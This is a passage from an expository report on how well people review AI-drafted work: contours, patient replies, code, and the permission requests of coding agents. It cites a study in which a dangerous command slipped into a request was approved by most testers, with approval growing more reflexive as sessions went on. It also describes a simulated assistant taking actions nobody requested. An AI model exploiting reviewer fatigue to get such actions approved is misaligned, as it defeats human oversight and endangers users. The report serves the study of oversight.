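The yearly test has shown that the software usually draws one side of an organ about 7 mm too far in. Reviewers have been leaving half of this error, a residual share of 0.5, and the department wants to detect a rise to 0.7. After staff have approved the month's contours, it picks patients at random and asks a clinician who has not seen the drafts to contour that side of the organ by hand. It then adds up the gaps across all the sampled patients:

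residual share = total gap between approved and unaided contours ÷ total gap between draft and unaided contours.

Two sources of random error affect the result. Edits vary by about 2 mm, as they did at Essen. Unaided contours vary by perhaps 4 mm, but an error in the unaided contour affects both gaps and partly cancels, so at a residual share of 0.5 it contributes only half that, or 2 mm. The combined error is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 mm. Dividing this by the draft error of 7 mm gives a spread of 0.4 in the residual share from one patient to the next.

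The number of patients needed is then roughly

patients = 6.2 × (spread ÷ rise to detect)².

The factor of 6.2 is (1.64 + 0.84)², which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise of 0.2, the review needs 6.2 × (0.4 ÷ 0.2)², or about 25 patients a month.

| Rise in residual share | Patients per month, draft 7 mm off | Patients per month, draft 3.5 mm off |
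|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 100 | About 400 |
| 0.2 | About 25 | About 100 |
| 0.3 | About 11 | About 44 |

Partial contours for 25 patients a month would take about four hours at ten minutes each, which a large department could manage. But if a software update halves the draft error, the department needs four times as many unaided contours to detect the same rise. The reviewer's influence therefore becomes harder to measure as drafts improve, which is also when staff are most likely to rely on them.

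Even 25 patients a month may be too few. A 5% monthly false alarm rate gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over twelve months. Reducing the monthly rate to 1% lowers that chance to 11% but raises the sample to about 40. The calculation also assumes that the department knows its starting value of 0.5 precisely. If that value comes from a single earlier month of the same size, the department needs twice as many patients. These samples measure the average reviewer, so following five people separately would require five times as many patients.

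A smaller department could pool its results over three months, but it would notice changes later. It could also use seeded errors for some of its checks. If it moves a line by 7 mm in a library case with an accurate reference contour, nobody has to draw anything by hand, and the only random error left is the 2 mm scatter in the edits. About 13 reviews would then be enough to detect the same rise of 0.2. However, reviewers may recognise a test case and take more care over it, whereas they can't prepare for a sample that the department chooses after they have approved the contours.

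## Whether the findings hold for text, code and agent actions

Contours are easier to review than most of what AI now produces. Reviewers can see the whole draft on the scan, and they learned their job by drawing the same lines by hand. A hospital can measure any error in millimetres and keep the draft for later comparison. Even so, the physicians at Essen left about 70% of a draft's error uncorrected.

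Other work lacks at least one of these advantages. A letter to a patient can omit a warning without any visible sign that it is missing. A code change can look correct but break a part of the program that the reviewer never opened. An AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself, may send more permission requests than anyone could read. Reviewers might therefore do worse in these fields, but the experiments are few and don't all measure the same thing.

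### Replies to patients

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. The study most like the contouring experiments, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), also involved radiation oncologists. Six of them in Boston each answered 26 messages from invented cancer patients, first unaided and then by editing replies that GPT-4 had drafted. Physicians who had not written any of the replies then recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained.

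The edited replies contained much the same mix of content as the drafts, and differed significantly from what the oncologists had written unaided. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies, but fewer instructions to come in and fewer explanations of what the doctor would do next. With the drafts, agreement between oncologists on content rose from a kappa of 0.10, little better than chance, to 0.52.

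As with contours, greater agreement does not show that the replies improved. Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft only to help word their own. In 11 of 156 ratings, the oncologists judged that the draft could cause severe harm, and in one that it could cause death. The main reason was that the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was. These ratings are of the unedited drafts, so they don't show how many of the dangers the oncologists removed.

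Unaided replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169 and edited replies 160. Drafts were therefore 135 words longer than unaided replies and edited replies 126 words longer, which gives 0.93 when calculated like the residual share. But extra length is not an error, and the study had no reference replies. The oncologists always wrote the unaided reply first, which should have helped them notice where the draft departed from their own view.

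Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch dangerous drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

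| Error in the draft | What the physician needed to notice it |
|---|---|
| A typing error in a drug's name | Careful reading |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No response to urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's message, read with that diagnosis in mind |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug | The same |

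In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. On average, each physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft and still miss the error. If at least 65% missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, then at least 20% changed something else and left the error in.

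Only five physicians noticed the problem in the reply about the child. Advice about stomach viruses can be sound in itself, so physicians had to think of a diagnosis the draft never mentioned. The mammogram readers had the same difficulty with cancers the AI had not marked.

Biro's physicians did not answer the same messages unaided, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without a draft. It was also a simulation, and people may take more care when a real child is ill. But 22% of the drafts contained a significant error, and if such errors are rarer in practice, physicians may miss a larger share of them.

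### When clinicians can ignore the draft

In both experiments, the physicians had to work from the draft, but in a real inbox they can ignore it and often do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In most of the live pilots that reported a figure, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one pilot they used only 2.6% with minimal or no edits. In another pilot, physicians tended to keep the draft's pleasantries but change its substance, which is the opposite of what Chen's results suggest.

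*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a similar result from audit logs at a large health system in New York, where 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports much higher use at a non-English-speaking hospital, where clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages.

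A clinician who sees that a draft is poor can ignore it and write her own reply, which offers some protection. This does not help when a fluent draft omits something important, because she is likely to keep it.

Clinicians will probably also keep more drafts as the software improves. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had drafted them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from Epic, a widely used medical records system, averaged 2.4. Drafts from two newer set-ups, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.5 and 1.4. The study did not measure actual editing time or safety.

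According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers commonly measure the editing of replies by message length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message sent. At the hospital where clinicians used 58% of the drafts, those who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its wording.

Such figures can mislead even more than a Dice score. Suppose a physician adds "Go to the emergency department now" to a 169-word draft about a stomach bug. She has kept 100% of the draft and lengthened it by less than 4%, but she has completely changed the advice. If a colleague rewrote the greeting and missed the emergency, that would count as a larger edit by these measures.

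Text has one practical advantage for research, because hospitals already hold years of replies that clinicians wrote without AI. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with physicians' real ones, drawing on 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Few hospitals could compare contours on this scale.

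### Computer code

Developers can run code to see whether it works, which isn't possible with a contour. Automated tests do this the same way every time, while a human reviewer's attention can drift. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. If the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding may affect both.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When reviewing the agent's code, 56% said they inspected the lines it had added and removed, and only 38% said they relied on automated tests. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code. These are the developers' own impressions, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample.

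Some experiments compare assisted work with unaided work. Wu and colleagues cite one in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code either unaided or starting from review comments that ChatGPT had drafted.

Developers given AI-drafted review comments concentrated on the places the AI had commented on and overlooked problems elsewhere, according to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026). *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes that these developers found a greater number of minor problems than developers working unaided, but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

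The result depends on how many of the serious problems the AI points out, as with the uncertainty map at Lund. Current models are far stronger than ChatGPT was in 2024 and may point out more of these problems.

### Changing the label on the code

Experiments on code have also come closer to separating anchoring from automation bias, by changing the code's supposed author but not the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which passages carried the label between participants.

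The participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. Earlier research linked longer looks at faulty code with finding more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found.

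In a second experiment, the label made people less willing to accept AI work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI had written every fix, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this, but there was a tendency to switch to the fix labelled as human.

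Neither result fits a general tendency to favour AI. But a reviewer who distrusts AI can still be anchored by its draft. Researchers could test for this by using the two-label design suggested earlier for contours and counting the faults that developers leave in the code.

Records of everyday work are as ambiguous for code as for contours. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Developers merged pull requests with an AI co-author faster than those written only by people, and left fewer comments and reviews on them. The co-authored changes may have been better or simpler, or reviewers may have checked them less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in this kind of review.

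### Permission requests from agents

A coding agent may also delete files, install software or send data to another computer while it works, and the finished code may show no sign of this. Many agents therefore ask the user before taking certain actions. The user can only approve or reject such a request, so partial correction, which accounted for much of the leftover error in contours, isn't possible.

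*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. The approval rate is the nearest equivalent to edit magnitude and has the same flaw. Here are two invented users who each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
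|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Inattentive user | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work. People may read a plan more carefully than a command, but a plan is also more likely to need changing.

To measure what users miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

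An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers rejected only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked to just 89.6%.

These figures call for caution, partly because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default in a product it sells. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

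People did much better in a study with fewer requests in plainer language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved those seven 40% of the time.

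Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Only about a third let it read private messages or buy a lounge pass.

Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and blocked fewer unrequested actions overall than the people who decided on every action. Some participants joined this group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

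Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. Among the developers in Wu's survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were not more cautious either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of such problems. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. This casts doubt on rules that rely on awareness, as Article 14 of the AI Act partly does.

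Repeated approvals may also be weak evidence of what people want. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that such approvals may reflect fatigue, and recommend that agents not treat them as a lasting preference.

### What each field can measure

The studies in each field cover different parts of the problem.

| | Residual share | Edit magnitude | Detection of seeded errors | Comparison with unaided work |
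|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contours | Measured at Essen | Hospitals can record it for every patient | Several small tests, mostly on finished plans | Several experiments |
| Patient replies | Not measured | Length, edit distance, share of the draft kept | Biro's test of 20 physicians | Chen and colleagues; past replies, as at Dartmouth |
| Code | Not measured | Rough signs only, such as comments and time to merge | Khojah and colleagues planted faults but did not score detection | Experiments on secure coding and on drafted reviews |
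| Agent actions | Does not suit a yes-or-no decision | Approval rate | Anthropic and Yan | Partial: Yan recorded some preferences beforehand |

Two findings from radiotherapy recur in other fields. The first is that people who start from a draft produce work closer to that draft than they would have produced alone. The evidence is clearest in Chen's experiment, and developers who started from drafted review comments behaved similarly. The evidence is weaker for agents, because a person who approves a command has no version of her own to compare it with.

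A small edit can result from a good draft or a poor check. This follows from the arithmetic, so it holds in any field. It applies equally to a reply sent unedited, a pull request merged without comment and a command approved in half a second.

### Why the numbers do not carry over

The physicians in Biro's study missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. This is very close to the residual share of 0.70 at Essen, but only by coincidence, because the Essen physicians typically corrected part of an error, whereas a physician in Biro's study either corrected the mistake or missed it. The tests on agents gave figures quite different from both.

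| What people reviewed | Reviewers | Share of items that were faulty or unrequested | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant's everyday actions | 34 members of the public | 39% (7 of 18) | 40% |
| Replies to patients | 20 physicians | 22% (4 of 18) | About 67% |
| A coding agent's commands | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 86% |

Reviewers missed more faults where faults were rarer, which is consistent with the prevalence effect. But the three tests also differ in the reviewers' expertise, the difficulty of the faults and what counts as a fault, so any of these could explain the pattern. A hospital or software company that wants a figure for its own reviewers will have to run its own test.

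Researchers could measure some errors in text in the same way as at Essen. Urgency is the obvious candidate, because Chen and colleagues found that errors in urgency accounted for most of the harmful drafts, and researchers can express it in days. Suppose a draft tells a patient to see a doctor within seven days, while an expert panel that has not seen the draft says she should come in today. If the physician changes the reply to three days, three of the seven days of error remain, a residual share of 0.43. With enough messages, researchers could fit the same kind of line as Guberina and colleagues did, and test whether physicians also correct a fixed share of a draft's error in text.
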